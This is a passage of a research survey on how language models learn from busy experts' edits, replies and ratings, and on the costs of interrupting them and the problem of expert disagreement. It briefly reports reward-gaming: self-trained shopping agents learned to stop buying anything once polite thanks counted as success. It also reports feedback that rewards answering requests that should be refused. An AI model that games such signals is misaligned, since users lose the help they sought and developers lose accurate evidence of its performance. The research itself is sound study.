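In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) instead use edits to change the model's weights. Each edit provides three training signals: the edited text is a demonstration, the draft and the edited text form a comparison, and the amount of editing is a quantity to minimize. They compared the first two signals, and combinations of them, using simulated users who either corrected everything or made only some of the corrections they wanted. They left out training on the third because it was hard to implement.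 All testing used the simulated user who corrected everything. The scores below are the average amount of editing relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
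| DPO on draft and edit | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Copying the edited text worked much less well when the editor only partly corrected the summaries, because the model treated them as ideal. DPO assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft. It did well on emails, but with a thorough editor it produced worse summaries than no training. Choosing among the models based on how much editing their outputs had needed so far was rarely the best method, but it had the smallest worst-case loss.

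A busy consultant will probably correct only some of a draft's faults, so it is safer to train a model to prefer her final letter to the draft than to treat the letter as a perfect example. She also can't edit enough letters for this method. Misra and colleagues trained on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. At 20 letters a day, even 10,000 would take her 500 working days, whereas CIPHER reduced editing within 200 documents.

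### Training on what users write next

People also correct models by replying to them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such replies into a training signal without a reward model or any labels. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. For word $y_i$, the signal is

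$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that word. If the probability of a word falls from 0.6 to 0.1 once the model sees the complaint, the signal is −1.8, and training makes that word less likely. A comparison would have given one verdict on the whole answer. If the user changes the subject instead, the signals tend to be close to zero.

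Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They used a subset in which users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and scores on four other benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. When they trained it on randomly chosen conversations instead, the AlpacaEval gain was only 1.4 points, and the score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell by 0.6.

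Another experiment tested whether a model could learn one person's style. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 replies. But the original did about as well when its prompt described the preference. Training on replies is therefore most useful for preferences that are hard to put into words, and this experiment didn't cover those.

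*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives reasons to be cautious about using replies as training data. More than half of users' messages later in conversations contained feedback, but it was hard to detect automatically. With the paper's best prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages in fully annotated conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Positive feedback could also be harmful, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

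Liu, Zhang and Choi then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, using either the criticism or only the original request, and trained two smaller models on the results. Including the criticism improved scores on short, simple questions in three of four comparisons. It lowered scores on longer, harder questions in all four, possibly because the models learned to guess at unstated wishes even when the request was clear.

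*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce the kind of answer that would receive a given comment, then prompts it for answers that would receive praise. Training on comments preserves details that a single score would lose. But the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models that see written criticism during training may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

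A user's thanks can be just as misleading. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), very small language models did simulated online shopping during the day and trained each night on attempts that seemed successful. When those attempts were selected using the benchmark's true score, the average test score rose from 13 to about 62 and stayed there. In another version, a separate model selected them based on the simulated users' reactions. On the first night, it counted polite thanks as success in three of five runs. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, because the shopping model had learned to stop buying anything.

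A stricter method of interpreting reactions first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five runs close to the true-score version for two weeks, but it accepted only about two lessons a day. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

Even if the model reads a user's reaction correctly, the reaction doesn't help if the user can't see the result. In a customer-service test, simulated customers thanked the model without access to the database that showed whether it had done the job, and about 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. The consultant can check the drug and dose in a letter, but she can't see whether the GP later misunderstood it, so her approval is better evidence that the prescription is correct than that the GP understood the letter.

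### Notes, instructions and weights

A correction can become a note that the model retrieves for similar cases, a change to its standing instructions, or a change to its weights. Each has different costs and risks:

| | Retrieved note | Revised instruction | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | A search and a longer prompt for each case | A longer prompt for each case | Training, and separate weights for each expert |
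| Undoing a lesson | Delete the note | Edit the text | Restore old weights or train again |
| How a lesson gets lost | The search doesn't find it | It conflicts with other instructions | Later training overwrites it |
| Where it applies | Cases the search treats as similar | Every case | Hard to predict |

Gao and colleagues chose to record preferences as written notes partly because training a separate model for every user would be expensive. They also point out that fine-tuning could undo the safety testing a model passed before release, and that users can read and change a written preference. With five retrieved preferences, CIPHER used about twice as many tokens as a baseline without learning for summaries and 27% more for emails. Putting whole past edits in the prompt used more than five times as many in both tasks.

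The single preference in the experiment works like a revised instruction. It helped a little with emails but made summaries worse than they were without any learning, because it pushed every document towards a style that suited only some of them. A shared instruction makes more sense when one standard covers every case, as the codebook does for tutoring transcripts.

Changing a model's weights can teach it patterns that nobody has described, but mistakes are harder to contain. Kongsilp's reaction-reading runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson could make up much of the training. Seven of 20 such runs learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. Each of an expert's first few corrections would also make up a large share of the training. It is safer to collect the corrections as notes, test them on later cases, and train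 only on those that hold up.

Training on correct examples can also cause forgetting if the examples are unbalanced. In the customer-service test, about three-quarters of the verified successes came from airline tasks. The larger of the two models trained on them improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which the training examples didn't include. With only three runs and small tests, the size of the drop is uncertain. A radiologist's corrections would be unbalanced too, because they concentrate on the findings the model gets wrong. Mixing in cases the model already handles well might protect its other skills, but Kongsilp didn't test this.

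Two simulations by Kleine Buening and colleagues were more encouraging. When a user's preference flipped after 250 replies, further training reversed the model's behaviour. When three compatible preferences were introduced one after another, for 500 replies each, the model learned the new ones without losing the old. Both tests used broad preferences about how to answer, and neither shows whether training can remove one mistaken rule and leave the rest intact. A developer who keeps the original corrections can retrain without the bad one.

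### Whether a correction applies to the next document

Suppose the consultant deletes a paragraph about driving from a discharge letter. The edit looks the same whether the patient doesn't drive, the hospital hands out a leaflet that covers driving, or the consultant thinks the advice should come from the GP. The first reason applies only to patients who don't drive, the second to everyone at the hospital, and the third to all her letters.

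CIPHER guesses which preferences apply to a document from its similarity to earlier ones. For summaries, the preferences it used were closest to the true one for that type of document 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Similarity can also mislead it about where a correction applies. Two letters about epilepsy may look almost identical, but a correction about driving is relevant only to the patient who drives.

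*Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* is the data company Databricks' account of its own commercial system for the same problem. The system is an assistant that answers questions about an organisation's documents. Experts review its answers and leave comments, which it stores and retrieves for later questions. InfoQ (2025), a trade publication, covered the method as part of Databricks' Agent Bricks platform, and Databricks has since made the assistant generally available.

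In Databricks' example, the assistant recommends a date function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which its users prefer. An expert points this out. The assistant should then apply the comment to other database questions, but not to a question about which charting tool to use. Databricks calls this scoping. The system must also determine which of its parts to change. When a user later asks how to find the difference between two dates, it adds PostgreSQL to its document search as well as its answer.

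Databricks reports that after 32 comments, answers to new questions met nearly 80% of expert expectations, up from 11.7%. A separate completeness score rose by 12 percentage points. However, language models scored the answers, the questions came from the company's own benchmark, and its researchers wrote the comments from a list of expectations they had already defined. The competing systems received no feedback. A baseline with all 32 comments in the prompt as standing instructions would have been more informative, because it would show how much the retrieval and scoping contribute.

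A model can also ask about scope directly, for example, "Should I leave out driving advice for all your patients?" The consultant can answer in seconds, and doing so could save her from deleting the paragraph every week. If the next patient doesn't drive, all three reasons lead to the same letter, so the model can wait to ask. If the next patient does drive and the consultant is too busy to answer, the model should keep the paragraph, because she is more likely to notice an unwanted warning than a missing one.

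## What changes when the teacher is a busy professional?

Most active learning relies on the oracle assumption, which is that the person asked always answers, is always correct, and needs the same effort for every question. A hospital consultant who is too busy to say whether she always leaves out driving advice breaks this assumption. In one afternoon, she might ignore one question because she is with a patient, answer another from memory and get the dose wrong, and answer a third in thirty seconds but then need ten minutes to find her place again.

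In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues criticise algorithms that treat teachers as static, reliable sources of information. Real teachers get tired and frustrated, and they change how they teach over time. A learner can allow for wrong answers by giving each answer less weight. Unanswered questions are harder to handle because they take some of the expert's attention without producing a label.

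### Learning which questions people will answer

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, treated unanswered questions as part of the learning problem. Their software agent commented on people's Instagram photos with questions such as "What kind of bird is this?" and used the replies to train a vision model. They use "socially situated learning" to mean learning by interacting with people in their own setting, which includes learning what those people are willing to answer.

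They describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which each action affects the next situation. The situation has three parts: the state of the environment (a new photo and any reply to the last question), the data collected so far, and the current vision model. The agent picks a question, adds the reply or the silence to its data, retrains the model and moves on. It tries to maximise the total over time of

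$$R = \alpha\, R_{\text{interaction}} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{knowledge}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The knowledge reward is the vision model's uncertainty about the answer, so it works like an acquisition function. The interaction reward comes from a classifier trained on past questions to predict whether a new question will get an informative reply. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the interaction reward and leaves ordinary active learning.

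The questions below come from the study, but the scores are invented to show the effect of $\alpha$:

| Question | Knowledge | Interaction | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 0.5 | Total, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these tools designed for someone left-handed or right-handed? | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| What are the light posts made of? | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.65** | 0.7 |
| What color is the shirt? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.9** |

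With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weighted sum can still give a score of 0.5 to a question that nobody would answer, if the model is uncertain enough. Multiplying the two rewards would give that question a score of zero.

Over eight months, the agent put questions to 236,000 social-media users. The share of its questions that got an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%, and the vision model's accuracy on a separate test set rose from 18.1% to 39.4%. The paper's abstract reports a 112% improvement, but these figures give closer to 118%. A version that used only the knowledge reward, which amounts to plain active learning, reached 31.4%. The full agent's accuracy was eight percentage points higher, a relative gain of 25.6%.

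The full agent did better than active learning because it got more answers. For the same number of answers, their vision models improved about equally. Active learning asked longer and harder questions, and its response rate fell to 12.3%. It received about 30,000 answers to nearly 275,000 questions, while the full agent received 70,000 answers to 236,000 questions. A version that used only the interaction reward got the most replies, but it kept asking about colours and times of day, and its vision model didn't improve.

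The experiment doesn't show that the method works with professionals. The participants were social-media users answering simple questions about their own photos, which takes seconds and may be enjoyable. The agent also learned which questions people would answer by asking hundreds of thousands of them about one question each. A single consultant might supply forty examples, which is very few for training a classifier to predict whether she will reply.

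A bigger concern is that the agent learned to ask fewer "why" questions, along with fewer about counting and actions, because they take effort to answer. An expert's reasons are often what the model most needs. An agent trained the same way in a busy department could end up asking "Is this date right?" more often and "Why did you change the dose?" less often.

Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) reports that Krishna hoped to move on to robots that people correct on the spot, and it also mentions health-care robots that ask staff to clarify procedures. It is unclear whether anyone has since repeated the experiment with professionals. Recent work on language models addresses the same problem, but it usually sets a penalty in advance for taking up the user's attention instead of learning from who replies. It also relies heavily on simulated users who answer every question, which partly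 restores the oracle assumption.

### When a question is worth an interruption

A model should ask a question if the time it is likely to save exceeds the time it takes:

$$p \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of an error that the answer would prevent, $L$ is the time the error would cost and $c$ is the time the question costs. This applies the trade-off behind GATE's effort term to a single question. Suppose an error costs 60 minutes and a question takes two. If the chance of error is 10%, asking saves 6 minutes on average and is worthwhile. At 2% it saves only 1.2 minutes, so the model shouldn't ask. The break-even point is 3.3%.

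The result depends on what $c$ includes. If the consultant needs five minutes to get back into her work, the two-minute question takes seven minutes of her time, and even a 10% chance of error no longer justifies asking it. Three such questions take 21 minutes if they arrive separately and 11 if they arrive together, so a model that can wait should ask its questions together.

The error may also take up less than 60 minutes of the consultant's time. If the consultant reads every letter before signing it and can fix the mistake in three minutes, a 10% chance of error adds 0.3 minutes of work on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a language-model assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its work, then compares asking with acting at once and, where possible, being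 corrected afterwards. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions with little effort, it often estimated that asking first had no benefit. But users can correct only the mistakes they notice, and a wrong dose is easy to miss.

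Sometimes the model has to decide whether to act or do nothing, as well as whether to ask. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* works through this choice for LookOut, a Microsoft program that looked for meetings mentioned in emails. LookOut did nothing, asked, or filled in the calendar, depending on how likely the user was to want an appointment and on how much each option would help or hinder them.

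The same approach works for the paragraph about driving in a discharge letter. Let $p$ be the chance that the consultant wants it. Suppose deleting an unwanted paragraph takes one minute, a missing one leads to 20 minutes of phone calls, and answering a question takes half a minute. The average time lost is then $1-p$ minutes if the model includes the paragraph, $20p$ if it leaves it out, and 0.5 if it asks. The model should leave the paragraph out if $p$ is below 2.5%, include it if $p$ is above 50%, and ask in between. If the consultant isn't available, it should include the paragraph whenever $p$ is above 4.8%.

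OpenAI's specification for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), has a similar rule in words. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious.

A cruder way to protect people's time is to cap the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested caps of one to three questions per task with eight language models and simulated customers. Its measure of effort counts one unit for each question, plus up to one unit if the question is hard to read and up to one if it isn't worth asking. A clear, useful question might score 1.2 units, and a muddled one about something already in the records might score 2.5. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions, their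 judgments of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time, excluding ties.

The caps reduced the burden of questions on the user by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward, the benchmark's score for completing the task. Having the model check each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%. But the capped models' reward fell by an average of 4.7 points out of 100. If each point meant a 1% chance of an hour's rework, the drop would add an average of 2.8 minutes per task. Without a cap, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions, and the caps roughly halved the burden. At two minutes a question, the caps would save about three minutes per task, barely more than the added rework. A cap does not depend on how serious a mistake would be, so it suits work in which mistakes are minor.

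Telling a model that its user is busy has a similar effect. In *LHAW* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 56% of task checkpoints when told its user was a busy executive, and 64.9% when told its user was a supervisor it could question freely. Each question to the executive helped about 40% more than each question to the supervisor.

A professional may also have several AI agents working for her at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase and sometimes lack a detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can search old orders for the detail, ask the manager, or work on other parts of the job. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the old orders contain the detail, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second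 has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, so after a few failures it makes sense to ask.

The best time to ask also depends on whether the agent has other work to do. If it does, asking early may be better, because the agent can keep working until the manager replies. Wang and Liu's model includes separate penalties for notifying the manager, for her answer and for delays, and an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. Which question she should answer first depends on all the others waiting, so no method that scores each agent's question separately is optimal. In simulations, penalties under the policy that Wang and colleagues propose were 18–31% lower on average than under three common rules for when to ask.

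### When people accept being asked

The rule needs an estimate of how disruptive an interruption is, which depends on its timing. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers did their normal work for five days with an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions about code quality. After developers had committed their code (saved a finished piece of work), they took up 52% of the offers. After they had rejected one of the assistant's edits, they took up 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

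This is awkward for interactive teaching, because an explanation would be most useful to the model when the user rejects an edit. The model could wait to ask until the developer next commits code, or until the consultant has signed the letter. Kuo and colleagues didn't test this. Their assistant offered help, and developers may be less patient with one that asks them to teach it.

Interruptions at natural breaks aren't always welcome either. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), an earlier study of an AI programming assistant, programmers engaged with 53% of the assistant's 398 unrequested interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They ignored about half of the messages that came when they finished a block of code, many of which only acknowledged the code and offered more help.

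People may not realise that a question needs an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that nearly all participants in one study answered a health chatbot's questions, but only 1 of 10 answered directly in the next study. Long chatbot responses and inconsistently placed questions may explain the difference. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical.

There is less evidence on fatigue. The developers' engagement rates stayed steady over the five days, but the number of machines in use fell from 18 to 8, so people who had tired of the assistant may have dropped out of the figures. The response rate in the Instagram experiment fell, but each person typically got only one question, so the drop isn't evidence of fatigue. Neither study can show how a consultant would feel after three months of daily questions.

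Answering clarifying questions can also make people check the result less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing each recommendation. Every participant received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

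If professionals react the same way, asking them a question makes them more likely to miss other mistakes. Suppose a letter has a 5% chance of containing another mistake that would waste an hour if missed, and answering a question lowers the consultant's chance of catching it from 90% to 70%. Asking then wastes an extra 0.6 minutes on average. When she misses the mistake, the model also loses a correction it would have learned from. But the participants weren't experts in the decisions they made, and a consultant who signs her letters may stay more alert.

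### Learning by taking part in the work

People learn much of a trade without asking many questions. In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that newcomers learn mainly by taking part in real work, starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm. They called this legitimate peripheral participation. Among the Liberian tailors they describe, apprentices learned to finish garments before they learned to cut them out, so they knew what each piece was for before they did work that could ruin the cloth.

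Apprentices also need to see skilled people at work. Lave and Wenger describe trainee butchers in a supermarket who wrapped meat where they couldn't watch the experienced butchers cut it. A model that receives only finished discharge letters is in much the same position, because the letters don't show which test results the consultant looked up or which sentences she deleted.

A model can be given work in the same order as an apprentice, starting with watching, then small tasks, then larger ones. The comparison is otherwise limited because a model has no medical career, whereas Lave and Wenger were describing how people become members of a community, with a reputation to build and colleagues to answer to.

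LookOut had simple versions of the first steps. It learned to recognise emails about meetings partly by watching how its user dealt with email. In its manual mode, it could also display a symbol whenever it would have acted, without acting. The user could see whether its guesses were any good before trusting it with the calendar. A model for discharge letters could go through similar stages, each with its own demands:

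| Stage | What the model needs | What the expert reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | A record of searches, drafts and edits, and a way to infer reasons from them | Hesitations, mistakes, working speed and other people's data |
| Practising in parallel | The same information she had before she wrote the letter | Her finished letters and the records behind them |
| Small real tasks | Permission to do work that she can check and undo | Her corrections |
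| Asking | A memory of what it has already seen, so that it doesn't ask again | What she chooses to answer |

Watching an expert work takes the least effort from her but reveals the most about her. It also captures information about patients and colleagues who may never have agreed to it. In the Instagram experiment, Krishna and colleagues used only public photos, and they messaged people 48 hours after each question to explain how to withdraw their answers. Hospitals have no comparable public material, and a manager could use a recording made to train the system to judge how fast a consultant works or how often she changes her mind.

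Collecting less data protects privacy, but it also limits what a model can learn. Kuo and colleagues recorded how developers responded to each offer of help, but not their source code, file names or full conversations with the assistant. These records were enough to learn when to interrupt, but they couldn't have taught a model what those developers consider good code. A hospital could keep a fuller record on its own computers, show the consultant each lesson before saving it and deny her managers access to the raw data.

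The model can't learn why the consultant deletes the paragraph about driving just by watching her. But after seeing her do it three times, it can ask one specific question at the end of her clinic, instead of a general one on the first day.

### What the expert gains and loses by teaching

The interruption rule is based on everyone's total time, but the person who answers the question may not be the one who benefits. If a GP's staff would lose an hour to a vague follow-up date, asking the consultant a two-minute question saves time overall, but she loses two minutes. Unless the hospital counts teaching as part of her job, she has a good reason to ignore the question. Baraka and colleagues list motivation among the properties of a good teachable robot, meaning that people should find that the benefits of teaching it outweigh the effort.

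Companies get busy professionals to train AI by paying them. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In late 2025, Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* put the daily total at over \$1.5 million. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of \$150 an hour and higher across the industry and describes the work as precarious.

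*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") by 科技迷M (2026) is a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. It describes Katya, a content marketer who had lost her work to AI. To train models for Mercor, she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. She wrote example requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria without knowing whose model they were for. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later.

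Another passage, quoted in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), describes workers swapping tips for staying awake after new tasks arrived at 7 p.m. Tired people probably give worse answers, but these accounts describe working conditions and don't measure data quality.

Experts may also teach things that aren't theirs to share. Some Mercor contractors keep their regular jobs, and Mercor's chief executive acknowledged that their work could expose trade secrets, according to Slashdot. A lawyer who explains how she negotiates a contract may reveal a client's strategy, even if she doesn't name the client.

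The pay, the insecurity and the monitoring are documented, but it is conjecture that professionals respond by withholding their best knowledge or deliberately teaching a model badly. The motive is easy to see, though it is stronger for some than for others. A contractor gains little by withholding knowledge that thousands of others are selling, while a hospital's only specialist in a rare disease has more to protect. Someone paid by the hour may also have a reason to prolong the teaching.

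An expert user has a reason to teach honestly as long as she keeps her job, because she has to correct every bad draft herself. That reason weakens if she expects her hospital to stop needing her once the drafts are good enough.

One way to check whether an expert is withholding knowledge from the model is to compare what she tells it with what she does in her own work. A gap alone wouldn't prove that she is, since tacit knowledge, haste and fatigue also produce gaps. Stronger evidence would be a gap that appeared only on tasks she expected the model to take over, and that closed when her employer guaranteed her job.

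## Whose judgment should a model learn when experts disagree or are wrong?

Experts can answer honestly and still contradict each other, and on some questions they may all be wrong. A developer then has to decide whose answers the model should learn from. Pooling the answers works well only if the experts share a standard and their mistakes are occasional and unrelated.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

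In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how much psychiatrists agree about AI systems' replies to people in distress. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each produced 90 replies.

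Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, using a shared rubric that described each point on a scale from 1 to 5. Before they started, they spent 90 minutes going through the rubric, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They didn't know which model had written which reply.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters and random error. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The other measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

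| Quality | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.598 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). However, the deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points, so the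 psychiatrists disagreed substantially about everything and somewhat more about the most dangerous cases.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook:

| Psychiatrist | Main concern | What counts as a failure | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety | A reply that could directly hurt the user | 4.19 |
| B | Engagement | A safe but cold reply that makes the user close the chat | 3.76 |
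| C | Cultural context | A reply that ignores the user's culture or the limits of AI | 3.64 |

These outlooks help explain the ratings for boundaries. C gave a high score only if a reply explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When A gave a reply 4 for boundaries, C nearly always gave it 2. Averaging the two scores gives 3, which doesn't reflect either standard.

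The low ICCs may exaggerate the problem for RLHF, however, because the version used here counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If A gives two replies 5 and 4 and C gives them 3 and 2, both would still choose the same reply in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model uses only such choices, which this study didn't collect. But the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. Ratings for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90 for B but only 0.05 for C, so they also differed in how they related one quality to another.

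Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every quality, yet they interpret C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scores as a sign that C saw the most harm. If 5 means the least harm, C was strict about the quality of the replies but lenient about harm, which doesn't fit the account of C as the most demanding rater.

Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves, as the experts who rescored business proposals often did. Because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, the study cannot separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and they call for replication with other panels.

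### Why experts agree on some questions

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found much more agreement on a closely related subject. Three communication experts judged 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across 21 questions about the support, so even the lowest value was above the psychiatrists' highest.

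One likely reason is that many of the questions were about what the text contained. Agreement was high on whether the supporter gave practical advice (a weighted kappa of 0.77) and explored the other person's experiences (0.76). Agreement was only 0.29 on whether a response communicated an understanding of those experiences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that experts have to guess when a question depends on someone's intentions or feelings.

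The psychiatrists similarly agreed most on active listening, which shows in a reply's wording, and least on boundaries, which depend on what an AI system ought to do. To rate harm, they also had to predict how a reply would affect a stranger. B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people receiving the same reply.

A shared rule also helps experts agree. The advertising experts in Google's study, whose kappas were around 0.8, applied a policy their employer had written. Psychiatry has no equivalent policy for chatbots, and its guidelines are written for clinicians who see patients over time.

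The choice of replies to rate may also affect the ICC. If most replies are about equally good, even small differences between raters can account for most of the variance in scores. Suppose real differences between replies and differences between raters each have a variance of 1, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the variance between replies falls to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, although the raters are just as careful. Replies from four capable chatbots probably differ less in quality than those from ordinary people comforting one another, which could explain some of the gap between the studies.

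### What averaging does to a divided panel

Suppose half of a group of experts prefer reply A to reply B with probability 0.95, and the other half prefer it with probability 0.05. If the developer pools their answers without recording who gave them, the rate is

$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05) = 0.5.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$. Fitting the two halves separately would give differences of +2.94 and −2.94. The reward model therefore scores the two replies equally, although no expert does, and training a language model on these rewards favours neither reply.

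A learner that seeks uncertain cases can waste many questions on this pair. Uncertainty sampling gives it the maximum score of 1 bit, and the score stays there after more answers because the pooled rate remains 0.5. Zhao and Jun's rule, which subtracts the estimated reward difference from its margin of error, has the same weakness. After 100 answers the margin is about 0.39 and the estimated difference is near zero, so the score is still positive. If the true difference were 1, the score would be about −0.56 after the same number of answers, and the learner would have stopped asking about the pair.

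A committee of models trained on the pooled answers would eventually stop querying the experts about the pair, as it would with the radiologists who split evenly over follow-up scans. But it would not detect that the experts are divided.

When groups of different sizes disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled answers tends to favor the larger group's choice, however weakly that group prefers it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. It proves that when there is hidden context, pooled training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

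Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose six of ten psychiatrists find reply A slightly warmer than reply B and would score A 6 out of 10 and B 5. The other four think A could endanger the user and would score A 0 and B 5. A's average score is 3.6 and B's is 5, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. If the reference model produces both replies equally often, training with the weak penalty $\tau = 0.1$ makes the language model produce A 98% of the time.

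Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that people can have a reason to misreport their preferences. A psychiatrist who wants reply A to win could rank its strongest rival below replies she considers worse. Experts who know they are in the minority have the most to gain from misreporting.

### Deliberation and clearer guidelines

One response is to have the experts discuss their differences until they agree. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would have worked for the psychiatrists. They argue that there may be no correct answer; as B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." They also argue that longer discussion might produce conformity without real agreement, and that settling the dispute would require someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

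Their argument is strongest on what an AI system ought to tell users. It is weaker on the ratings themselves, because C's standard was clear enough to write down. The rubric could have included an item on whether the reply says it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists would probably have agreed on the answer. A hospital could then decide separately whether to require that statement. The 90-minute session evidently didn't reveal this difference, and nobody has tested whether a longer one would. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further calibration might resolve some of the differences.

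Psychiatry's history suggests that written criteria have limits. Poor agreement between clinicians was one reason for creating the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. In field trials of its fifth edition, published in 2013, agreement still ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

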